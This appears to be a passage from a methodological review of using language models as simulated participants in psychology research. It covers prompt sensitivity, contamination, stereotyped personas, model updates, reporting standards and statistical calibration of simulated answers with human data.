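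The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, a version of their report on 12 rebuilt studies, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reworded their persona prompt in two ways without changing its content, and tested this with two models on two of the studies. The rewording changed their score for whether people and models agree that an effect exists by at most 8.8 percentage points, whereas switching to a different type of persona could change it by more than 32. So rewording a prompt may leave the conclusion about an effect the same even if it changes individual answers.

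*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* found that other choices made a large difference. It simulated the same 85 people with 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, persona detail and way of presenting the questions. The people had filled in two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on their gut feelings about Black and White Americans, and their scores on the two correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. GPT-3.5 came closest to the human correlation, with 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but the same setup gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

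With 85 participants, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.11, so some of these jumps are due to chance. But chance alone would keep nearly all the results between about −0.1 and 0.5. The small sample also makes it hard to tell which settings are best, because a researcher who picks the ones that best match 85 people is partly fitting noise. When the study split the people at random, the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24, about as much as the simulated correlations differed from the human ones (0.26).

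The study reran part of Argyle and colleagues' work with 66 alternative setups. Agreement between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so another equally defensible setup could have led to a different conclusion about silicon samples.

Stable answers can still be wrong. GPT-4's ratings of the original and reworded moral scenarios correlated at 0.99 because the model missed the changes in meaning.

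### Answers that vary too little

Simulated participants give answers that are too much alike, even to open-ended questions. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked people and four models open-ended questions and sorted the answers into five categories. A hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five.

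They attribute this to training that rewards a model for producing likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because a model scores best in such training when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, including rare ones. The further training that makes a model helpful is probably a larger cause, as Wang and colleagues suspect for the GPT models.

Low variation inflates standardized effects, which is especially harmful when a researcher uses a simulation to decide how many people to test. For an 80% chance of detecting a standardized difference $d$, the formula given earlier for pairs of stories (with $r=0$) gives about $15.7/d^2$ people per group. Suppose the true difference between conditions is 0.3 scale points, and the simulation reproduces it exactly. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, then $d=0.20$ and she needs about 394 people per group (the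 exact calculation gives slightly more than the formula). If the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5, then $d=0.60$ and she will plan for about 45.

With 45 people per group, her experiment has only about a 15% chance of detecting the effect. Even a significant result could mislead her, because a difference has to reach about 0.63 points, twice the true difference, to be significant in a sample of that size.

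She can avoid this mistake by taking the standard deviation from human data on the same scale, such as a published study or a small pilot, and using the simulation only to estimate the difference in points. But that estimate may be wrong too. If the true difference is 0.15 points, she needs about 1,570 people per group.

Raising the temperature is a poor remedy for answers that vary too little. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.4, the model began to write nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's. In Liu and colleagues' test with Gemma 4, the model agreed with human results about equally well at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. Lower temperatures tended to work better for tasks on reasoning errors and higher ones for games, so no single setting suits every experiment.

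Simulated answers can also match the human standard deviation but have a different distribution. If half of the participants answer 2 and the other half 6, the standard deviation is 2, but a model can produce the same figure with random answers around 4. Researchers should therefore compare the whole distribution and check whether answers to related questions correlate. A person who gives one question a low rating often gives the next a low rating too, a pattern that random variation lacks. In the study with 252 setups, setups that did well on one of these measures often did badly on another.

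### Results the model may already know

Contamination is mainly a problem when researchers use old experiments to decide whether to trust a model with a new one. If the model did well on the old experiments partly because its training data described them, it will do worse on one that nobody has run. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios.

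*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models and found that they could recall items from well-known questionnaires, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a given score.

#### New and unpublished studies

The cleanest test uses experiments whose results are unpublished or appeared after the model's training data ended. GPT-4 passed such a test on survey experiments, as described earlier. The researcher has to turn off web search and, with most commercial models, rely on the company's stated cutoff date. If the training text is public, she can search it for the study, but many open-weight models, which anyone can download, come without it. Conde and colleagues warn that detection methods that don't use the training text can miss contamination.

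*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), a study of two vaccination trials, calls for researchers to register simulated predictions before a trial begins. Registration keeps them from adjusting the prompt once they know the result. But a model that predicts a new study closely resembling old ones, such as another experiment on gains and losses, may still fail on a question that nobody has studied.

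Hullman and colleagues describe a way to estimate a model's accuracy even if it has memorized some of the material. The researcher lists every scenario she cares about, such as all combinations of the number of players and the amount of money in a game. She then tests people on a random sample of them. The model's average error on the sample is a fair estimate of its average error on the whole list, because memorized scenarios are as common in the sample as in the list, apart from chance differences. The estimate does not apply to scenarios outside the list.

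#### Altered materials

Another approach is to rewrite an old study so that the model can't match its exact text. Liu and colleagues did this with two studies and four models. One version used different wording, and another replaced the names of people and places with general descriptions.

The exact wording made little difference in either study. The first was Knobe's, in which people are more likely to call a harmful side effect intentional than a helpful one. The models' agreement score fell from 0.97 to 0.92 in both versions. The second was a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to send to a stranger who may return some of it. The score was poor from the start, at 0.35, and stayed between 0.32 and 0.35.

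This doesn't rule out contamination, because a model can recognize a famous design without having memorized the article. Textbooks, lecture notes and websites describe such experiments and their results in many ways. A model trained on these descriptions may have learned the expected result, and new wording won't hide the design.

Liu and colleagues therefore also asked two models whether they recognized the studies. DeepSeek V3.2 identified Knobe's study every time and GPT-OSS 120B 5% of the time, yet both reproduced the effect almost perfectly. DeepSeek identified the trust game in 95% of runs and GPT-OSS in 65%, but neither reproduced people's behavior. At least in these two studies, recognition was neither necessary nor sufficient for closely matching human results.

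*CogGym* (2026) similarly reports that commercial models named the exact title of the source article in 3.26% of cases and open-weight models in 0.11%, and that recognition did not seem to affect how well the models matched people. But asking for the exact title is a strict test of recognition, since a model could have learned a study's design and still get the title wrong.

#### Naming the experiment

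*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows that a model can behave differently when it recognizes the experiment it is in. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people say which of three lines matches another line after several actors have all given the same wrong answer, and about a third go along with the actors.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with a group's wrong answer when the prompt described a routine group task. When the prompt called the task a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, the model went along 83.3% of the time. It sometimes stated the correct answer and explained that it was following the group before giving the wrong one. When strings of symbols replaced the lines, it still went along 39.2% of the time. Those materials were new, so memorized text is an unlikely explanation.

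The model may have learned what participants in this experiment are supposed to do, or the word "conformity" may have worked as an instruction. Giving the task a wrong name would help to separate these explanations, but Bose did not try it. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, with or without the name, unless the prompt also described them as agreeable. In either case, researchers should leave the name of the effect out of their prompts. They can add it in a separate run to see how much it changes the answers.

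Altered materials can also change the task. Anchoring is the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. In Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B ignored the number when estimating real quantities and relied on it almost completely when estimating invented ones. The number was the only information available about the invented quantities, so it was reasonable to use it, and the result doesn't show that a human bias appears once the model can't use memorized facts.

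*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) turned the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, into a story about a crashing airplane. The model Aya-23 chose to act in about 30% of its answers to the trolley version and in all of its answers to the airplane version. This may be an inconsistency, but people might also answer the two versions differently. Finding out requires giving the airplane version to people as well.

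Repeating experiments with new participants also shows how closely a model can be expected to match the original human answers. For *CogGym*, 521 people repeated 15 of the experiments. Their averages explained 84% of the variation in the original human averages, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap suggests that noise in the human data does not fully explain the model's errors.

### Groups as outsiders see them

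A persona prompt that names a social group can produce answers that sound like an outsider's idea of that group. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because writers seldom mention their own identity, so much of the text that mentions a group is about its members rather than by them. A model asked to answer as a person with impaired vision may therefore draw mostly on what sighted people have written.

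Wang and colleagues tested this with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers compared four models' answers about what it is like to belong to a group with both sets of human answers, using six measures of similarity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The researchers found no such pattern when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

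The models also made groups look more uniform than they are. When answering as non-binary people, they often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns. Real participants gave more complicated answers, and one used both "he" and "they". The models date from 2023 or earlier, but Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as companies train models on the same kind of text.

Using a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of "a Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of group members, though not all the way. But names can't indicate a disability. A researcher who only wants varied answers, for example to find out how people might misunderstand a question, may not need identity labels. Random personas with details such as pets and favorite meals produced the most varied answers in three of the four models.

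Weeber and colleagues found a different distortion in somewhat newer models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In each of their four experiments, about 500 human participants judged descriptions of people, for example as job applicants or possible neighbors and relatives. The participants gave lower ratings to Muslims and to people from mostly Muslim countries. Some models instead rated Syrians above Poles or Ukrainians. Several models also rated men below women, by up to 0.26 points, although the human participants' ratings of men and women did not differ significantly.

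In human research, detailed descriptions help hide the study's topic, so people answer more honestly. Weeber and colleagues think that mentioning a group to a model triggers the socially acceptable answers it learned in training. The pattern was strongest in models trained to follow instructions, which supports this explanation. A researcher who simulates a discrimination study with such a model could therefore predict the opposite of the human result.

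An accurate overall average can hide this kind of error. Let $\bar\varepsilon_1$ and $\bar\varepsilon_0$ be the model's average errors for two groups. The simulated difference between the groups is then off by

$$\bar\varepsilon_1-\bar\varepsilon_0.$$

If a model overestimates donations by $1 in one group and underestimates them by $1 in another group of the same size, the overall average is right, but the difference between the groups is off by $2. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

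The researcher should therefore compare simulated and human answers separately for each group in her study. This requires answers from members of each group, and those who sign up for online studies may not be typical of that group. Simulated answers that match those of women as a whole can still be wrong for Black women or older women.

### Updates that change the results

A commercial model can change while its name stays the same, as GPT-4 did while Georgiou and colleagues were using it to score recalls. Between May 23 and July 3, 2023, its correlation with the average human scores rose from 0.89 to 0.944. They switched to a frozen version from June, whose scores correlated at 0.937 with the human averages and at 0.99 with the July scores. Because the frozen version and the July model agreed so closely, the difference from May probably came from an update, not random variation between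 runs.

This update improved the scoring, but a researcher who had scored one condition in May and the other in July could have mistaken the effect of the update for an effect of her manipulation. Researchers can prevent this by using a frozen version of the model or by alternating between conditions throughout scoring.

She can also run a small set of test prompts several times at the beginning and end of data collection. If the answers differ more between the two periods than within a single day, the model has probably changed. The test can miss changes that affect only other kinds of prompts. It also can't help someone who wants to repeat the study years later, when the company may have withdrawn the version she used.

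### What to record

To make a simulation repeatable, the researcher should keep and publish:

- the exact model version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of "GPT-4o", and the service that ran it
- the dates on which she collected the answers
- the full text of every prompt, including personas, example answers and the order of the questions
- all settings, such as temperature, reasoning effort and whether the model could search the web
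- every raw output, before any conversion into numbers
- every exclusion, with the reason and the condition it came from
- every other model, prompt and setting she tried

Researchers need the raw outputs because models don't always answer in the requested form. In the study with 252 setups, the share of simulated participants with complete answers ranged from 21% to 100%. Some of Weeber and colleagues' models refused to make hiring decisions. If refusals are more common in one condition, leaving them out can create or hide a difference between conditions, so Bose counts them as a separate outcome.

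An open-weight model is the best choice for a study that others should be able to repeat, because they can download the same model and run it for as long as they have suitable hardware. If only a commercial model is good enough for the task, the researcher can also run the simulation on an open-weight model, so that others can repeat at least that part when the commercial model is no longer available.

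## Deciding what simulated data may be used for and combining them with human data

A researcher whose simulated answers pass every check still has to decide what she may conclude from them. Some critics think no degree of accuracy would justify replacing people with a model. Others accept simulated answers for finding ideas but not for testing them, or accept them once researchers have used human answers to correct the errors in them.

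### Objections of principle

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, an article in the journal *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, lists six mistakes behind the idea of replacement:

- equating the prediction of tokens with human intelligence
- treating a model as the average human
- taking agreement between a model's answers and people's for an explanation of people's behavior
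- attributing human qualities to AI systems
- treating social identities as if each had a fixed essence
- using model data in place of human evidence

Better engineering may remove some of these problems, such as stereotyped answers, but the article argues that others would remain because a model and a person can give the same answers through different processes. In Wang and colleagues' memory tests, for example, Llama 3.3 70B repeated seven digits from its notes, about as many as people can repeat from memory, but this doesn't show that people lose the eighth digit for the same reason the model does.

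*LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) traces the dispute to a question in the philosophy of science about what makes one thing a scientific model of another. Engineers can learn about a bridge from a scale model because the two share the properties that matter. Nobody knows which properties a language model shares with the human mind, because its training produces a computation too complex for people to follow. On a strict view, matching human answers is therefore not enough, because a flawed process can produce correct results in one experiment and fail without warning in the next.

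In *The illusion of artificial inclusion*, William Agnew and colleagues (2024) reviewed proposals to replace participants with AI and concluded that these conflict with basic values of research with people, including representation and inclusion. If a researcher simulates blind people instead of asking them, they can't tell her that her questions miss what matters to them. A more accurate model wouldn't solve this, because blind people would still have no part in the research. The objection is stronger for studies that will affect how others treat a group than for studies in which volunteers memorize word lists.

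### What prediction alone can justify

Defenders reply that a prediction can be useful even if nobody knows how the model made it. Flórez Sánchez connects this reply with reliabilism, the view that a good record of correct results can justify relying on a simulation whose workings are unknown.

Simulated data can be useful when only the result matters. A researcher deciding which of 20 stories to test first needs the model only to choose better than chance, not to provide a theory of memory. Stanford University (2025) lists cheap pilot studies, tests of assumptions and estimates of sample size among the possible uses. Estimating sample size this way is risky because simulated effects are often too large. Even *Six Fallacies* accepts models for role-play and rapid hypothesis testing, provided researchers validate the output against human data.

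But prediction alone can't justify an explanation. Suppose a psychologist thinks that people forget a story because similar stories interfere with it. A model that has no such interference might still predict exactly how much they forget, so its success wouldn't support her theory.

A model's record of accurate predictions also has to come from cases similar to the new one. Hullman and colleagues describe proposals to simulate people from the past, groups that are hard to reach, and answers to questionnaires too long for anyone to finish. A model would be most useful in these cases, but they are also where researchers have the fewest human answers to check it against. Likewise, a model's success at predicting opinions about short scenarios gives little reason to trust its predictions of free recall.

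### Heuristic validation and statistical calibration

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated answers. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model matches people in some studies and then rely on it in related studies without testing people again. In statistical calibration, they collect human answers in the study itself and use them to correct the simulated ones.

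Heuristic validation can't support a confirmatory claim, meaning a claim that a planned study has tested a hypothesis about people. Hullman and colleagues, following Ludwig and co-authors, give two requirements for replacing human answers with a model's. The model must not have seen the relevant scenarios in training, and its errors must not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. For example, errors that differ between two experimental conditions can create an effect that people don't show. The researcher can rule this out only by testing people in both conditions, which removes the need to replace them with the model.

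Standards can be lower for exploration, because a false lead wastes a follow-up study but doesn't become a published finding. Researchers can simulate many versions of an experiment and test only the most promising on people. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* that simulated participants reproduced the direction of human effects in three foreign-policy experiments. They recommend such simulations for choosing what to test on groups of people. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Manning and co-authors in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects.

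That is a serious limit, since many effects in psychology are small and most new ideas are wrong. Suppose 10 out of 100 possible manipulations work in people. A simulation that flags 80% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90 gives the researcher 26 candidates, of which 8 work. If it flags 75% of the other 90, as a model that produces significant effects almost everywhere might, she gets about 76 candidates, of which still only 8 work, so she has hardly narrowed her search. Ranking the candidates by predicted effect may help more than counting significant results, but how much it helps has to be tested in each field. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their simulated rankings along with the human results.

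Some uses of simulated data in planning a study don't require realistic answers. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman suggests having a model generate artificial data under different assumptions, including awkward ones. In data for a memory experiment, a third of the simulated participants might recall nothing, or one story might account for the whole effect. The researcher can then check whether her analysis would give a sensible answer, without making any claim about people.

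### Piloting with simulated participants

Simulated participants can also help find unclear questions. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this by examining the reasoning a model produces before it answers. The program creates 50 personas from the population the researcher wants to study, and the open model GLM-5.2 answers the questions as each persona. Claude Opus 4.8 then searches the reasoning for signs that a question has several possible meanings.

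One survey asked how often people had encountered content made or altered with AI in the past 30 days. A simulated participant with little knowledge of AI reasoned that it couldn't recognize such content, and answered "not sure". Another reasoned that its knowledge of AI would help it notice more, and answered "often". The question was supposed to measure how much AI content people see, but both answers depended on how well the participant could spot it. The question is worth fixing even if no real person would have given either answer, and even if the written reasoning isn't what led the model to its answer.

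Hazra and colleagues compared three ways of finding faults in this survey, which has 112 questions if each table row counts as one. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (essential).

| | Program with simulated participants | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Six paid participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms of questions | 82 | 34 | 103 |
| Average rating of these criticisms | 2.44 | 2.31 | 1.53 |
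| Suggestions of things the survey left out | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The program caught 49 errors of at least moderate importance that Claude Opus 4.6 missed, and missed 11 that Opus 4.6 caught. But this doesn't show that the simulation caused the difference, because the program also used a newer version of Claude to write its criticisms and gave it a catalog of common design errors. The average ratings of the two were nearly the same, so the program's main advantage was that it found more errors. A fairer test would give the same version of Claude the same catalog, with and without the simulated reasoning.

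The comparison with people also has limits. All six participants filled in the survey, but only some wrote comments, and comments show less than an interview would about how people understood each question. All the results come from one survey, and nobody knows how many faults it had, so the share the program caught is unknown.

In a second study, 12 researchers used the program on their own designs. One was studying women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia. The program flagged that her questions were written as if every household had a husband, although many of the women were widowed or had never married. It also flagged a question about the SIM card in "that phone" that went to women who had said they had no phone. She had already corrected similar problems during fieldwork.

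The program was weaker where it lacked background knowledge. Researchers studying people in India and Ethiopia thought some of the personas were outdated or didn't fit local conditions, and one recognized an Indian stereotype from the 1980s. The program also split tables of questions into single questions, so it couldn't suggest changing the scale of a whole table. When the 12 researchers disagreed with the program's severity rating for a problem, they lowered it about four times as often as they raised it.

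It is uncertain whether simulation saves time or money. Hazra and colleagues call the program time-saving, but of the 11 researchers who answered the question, four reported spending less time than when reviewing a study by themselves, five more, and two about the same. The pilot with six people cost $200, roughly as much as several rounds of the program. Simulation therefore isn't much cheaper than a small pilot, though it may find different problems.

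A simulated pilot of a memory experiment could reveal an ambiguous instruction. For example, Georgiou and colleagues asked readers to recall "the story", and this wording may have led them to hold back some of the shuffled clauses. But models don't forget what is in their input, so the researcher needs a pilot with people to find out whether a story is too long or a recognition test too easy.

### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

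A researcher making a confirmatory claim needs human answers in the study itself, and simulated answers can then make the estimate more precise. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which Chen, Guo and Li (2026) explain in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*.

Suppose she wants to know how absorbing a population would find a story, on average. She asks $n$ people to rate it and has a model predict each person's rating from a description of that person. The model also predicts ratings for $N$ further descriptions from the same population. Let $Y_i$ be the rating from person $i$, $f_i$ the model's prediction for that person, and $\tilde f_j$ its prediction for the further case $j$. The estimate is

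$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lambda\tilde f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-\lambda f_i\right).$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the predictions count. If it is 0, the estimate is simply the average human rating.

Suppose that 200 people give the story an average rating of 5.2 out of 10, while the model's predictions for the same people average 6.4. Its predictions for 10,000 further cases average 6.5. The model's predictions for the 200 people are 1.2 points too high on average, so with a weight of 1, we subtract 1.2 from 6.5 and get an estimate of $6.5+(5.2-6.4)=5.3$. This is 0.1 higher than the human average because the model predicts ratings that are 0.1 lower for these 200 people than for the 10,000 further cases.

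To see why the bias cancels, write $E$ for the average over the whole population:

$$E[\hat\theta]=\lambda E[f]+E[Y]-\lambda E[f]=E[Y].$$

The estimate adds one average of the model's predictions and subtracts another. If the model rated everything another three points higher, both averages would rise by three and the estimate would still be 5.3. The method therefore does not require the model to be accurate.

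The method needs the 200 people and the 10,000 descriptions to be random samples from the same population. If the people are students and the descriptions are of adults of all ages, the model's average predictions and its errors may both differ between the two groups. If the errors differ, the model's bias among students is the wrong correction for everyone else. Researchers can reweight the data if they know how the groups differ, but that adds another assumption. Random sampling ensures that the errors average out over many samples, but as with any survey, a single study can still give a wrong answer.

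The researcher must also not use the 200 human answers to choose or train the model. If she adjusts her prompt until the predictions fit these answers, the model will make smaller errors for these 200 people than for the rest of the population, and the correction will be too small. She should develop the prompt on other data.

Choosing the weight can cause a similar problem. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) recommends cross-fitting, which the free package performs automatically. It splits the human data into two halves, finds the best weight in each half and applies it to the other half. No answer then influences the weight used to correct it, and the researcher can still use everyone's data.

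### How much the simulated answers add

Let $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the human ratings and the predictions. The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}-\frac{2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{n}+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

The middle term is the benefit. If the sample happens to contain many people who love stories, their ratings will be too high, but a good model's predictions for them will be high as well. Subtracting the predictions removes part of this bad luck. The last term is the cost, since the predictions bring in random variation of their own. The variance is smallest when

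$$\lambda=\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{\sigma_f^2}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}.$$

With this weight, the estimate is as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-r^2\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

people without any predictions, where $r$ is the correlation between people's answers and the predictions for them. The table gives this effective sample size for 200 people.

| Simulated cases | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.8$ |
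|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 209 | 229 | 294 |
| 1,000 | 216 | 253 | 429 |
| 10,000 | 219 | 265 | 537 |
| unlimited | 220 | 267 | 556 |

Ten thousand simulated cases are worth 19 extra people if the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers is 0.3, and 337 if it is 0.8. Generating more cases hardly helps, because how well the model predicts individual answers limits the gain.

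The correlation in this formula is between predicted and actual ratings across individual people. GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the effects of different survey experiments, but that figure doesn't measure how well the model predicts which person will give a high rating. Predictions made without personas have no correlation with individual ratings of a single story, so the effective sample stays at 200 even if the model predicts the average exactly.

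People's inconsistency also limits how large the effective sample can be. If their answers on two occasions correlate at 0.5, even a perfect prediction of each person's typical answer would correlate with a single answer at about 0.71, and the effective sample could be no larger than 400.

These gains look modest for 10,000 simulated answers, but using those answers without a correction can give a worse estimate than leaving them out. Suppose the human ratings in the example have a standard deviation of 2 and the simulated ones a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.5.

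| Data | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 5.2 | 4.92 to 5.48 |
| 10,000 simulated answers, uncorrected | 6.5 | 6.48 to 6.52 |
| 200 people and 10,000 simulated cases, calibrated | 5.3 | 5.06 to 5.54 |

The uncorrected interval is by far the narrowest, and it is more than a point away from people's answers. It reflects only the uncertainty about the model's average answer.

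*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) presents the large number of cheap answers as an advantage because it gives an experiment more power to detect an effect, but that power applies to effects in the model. Suppose a manipulation has no effect on people, but the simulated averages differ by 0.05 standard deviations. A test at the 5% level would be significant about 6% of the time with 100 simulated participants per condition and about 94% of the time with 10,000, so adding simulated data would make the researcher more likely to publish a false result.

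### The mixed subjects design and its costs

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) use calibration to plan experiments. Their method shows how large a study's effective sample will be and how to divide a budget between people and predictions. Hullman and colleagues report that they tested it by adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The effective sample rose to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. In the formula for an average, a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions would produce this gain. Krsteski and co-authors used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

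Whether such gains are worthwhile depends on the prices of participants and predictions. Van Loon and Kanopka give an example in which each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. Predictions for 200 people and 10,000 further cases then cost $102. If the correlation is 0.3, they replace 19 people, who would have cost about $97, so the researcher loses money. At the same correlation, predictions for the 200 people and only 1,000 further cases cost $12 and replace 16 people, saving about $70. At a correlation of 0.8, the 10,000 cases are worth nearly $1,700.

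The same guide shows a much larger benefit in an example with invented data, where the predictions correlate with the outcomes at about 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other. With a budget of $5,000, the software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated cases instead of 1,000 people, which lowers the expected standard error from 0.060 to 0.043. A researcher would need about 1,900 people to achieve that without simulated cases. At a correlation of 0.35, the benefit would be far smaller, so researchers should estimate the correlation in a pilot before they plan on having fewer participants.

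Calibration also takes work, and the correction can be inaccurate if the human sample is small. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's bias well may already have enough to answer her question. Calibration is most attractive when each human answer is expensive and a little more precision matters, as in some medical studies.

#### Comparing conditions

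In an experiment with two groups, the researcher can calibrate the average in each condition and subtract one from the other. She can give each condition its own weight if the model predicts answers better in one than the other. She can also have the model predict each simulated person's answer under both conditions. Like running each persona twice, this makes the comparison more precise but doubles the number of predictions.

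*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes predictions in such experiments as auxiliary measurements. Like a test that participants take before an experiment, they can make the result more precise but don't replace it.

In many memory experiments, each person takes part in both conditions, for example by studying both concrete and abstract words. Chen and colleagues show that the relevant correlation is then between each person's actual and predicted differences between conditions. A model might predict quite well who has a good memory but fail to predict who benefits most from concrete words. Such a model would not improve an estimate of the average benefit.

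Being able to choose the estimator after seeing the results gives researchers too much freedom. The software by van Loon and Kanopka offers seven estimators, one of which ignores the predictions. In their demonstration, the true effect is 0.30 and the seven estimates range from 0.15 to 0.50. All seven confidence intervals contain the true value, but only five of the estimates are significant. Researchers should therefore register the estimator, the model and the prompt before they collect the data.

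### Calibration with recall scores and stories

For most memory experiments, calibration is probably more useful for model ratings of texts than for simulated participants. A short description of a person is a poor predictor of how many clauses she will recall, so the correlation between simulated and human recall will usually be low. The same method works for ratings, where the correlations can be much higher. Hullman notes in her post that people's ratings of a text tend to vary less than their answers in an experiment, so calibrated model ratings may save more human work.

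Suppose 1,000 people have recalled a story. A model scores all the recalls, and a trained person scores a random 100 of them. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9, the 100 human scores and the model's scores for the other 900 recalls are together worth

$$\frac{100}{1-0.81\times0.9}\approx369$$

human scores. At 0.65, the correlation that Kleiman and colleagues found in a clinical memory test, they are worth about 161. The correction also removes a model's tendency to score too generously. But GPT-4 was too generous with some of Martinez's stories and too strict with another, so the researcher needs a separate random sample of human scores for each story. A single correction for all stories would leave the comparison between them wrong.

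A researcher can also calibrate predictions about materials. For example, she can test a random 40 stories from a pool of 1,040 model-written ones on people, and have a model predict the average recall of each story in the pool. If the predictions correlate at 0.6 with the measured averages, combining the two estimates how well people remember stories from this pool about as precisely as testing 61 stories without predictions. This treats the stories as a sample, as Clark demanded. However, 40 stories are few for estimating the best weight to give the predictions, and the result applies only to the pool. If all the stories come from four templates, calibration can't make them represent stories in general.
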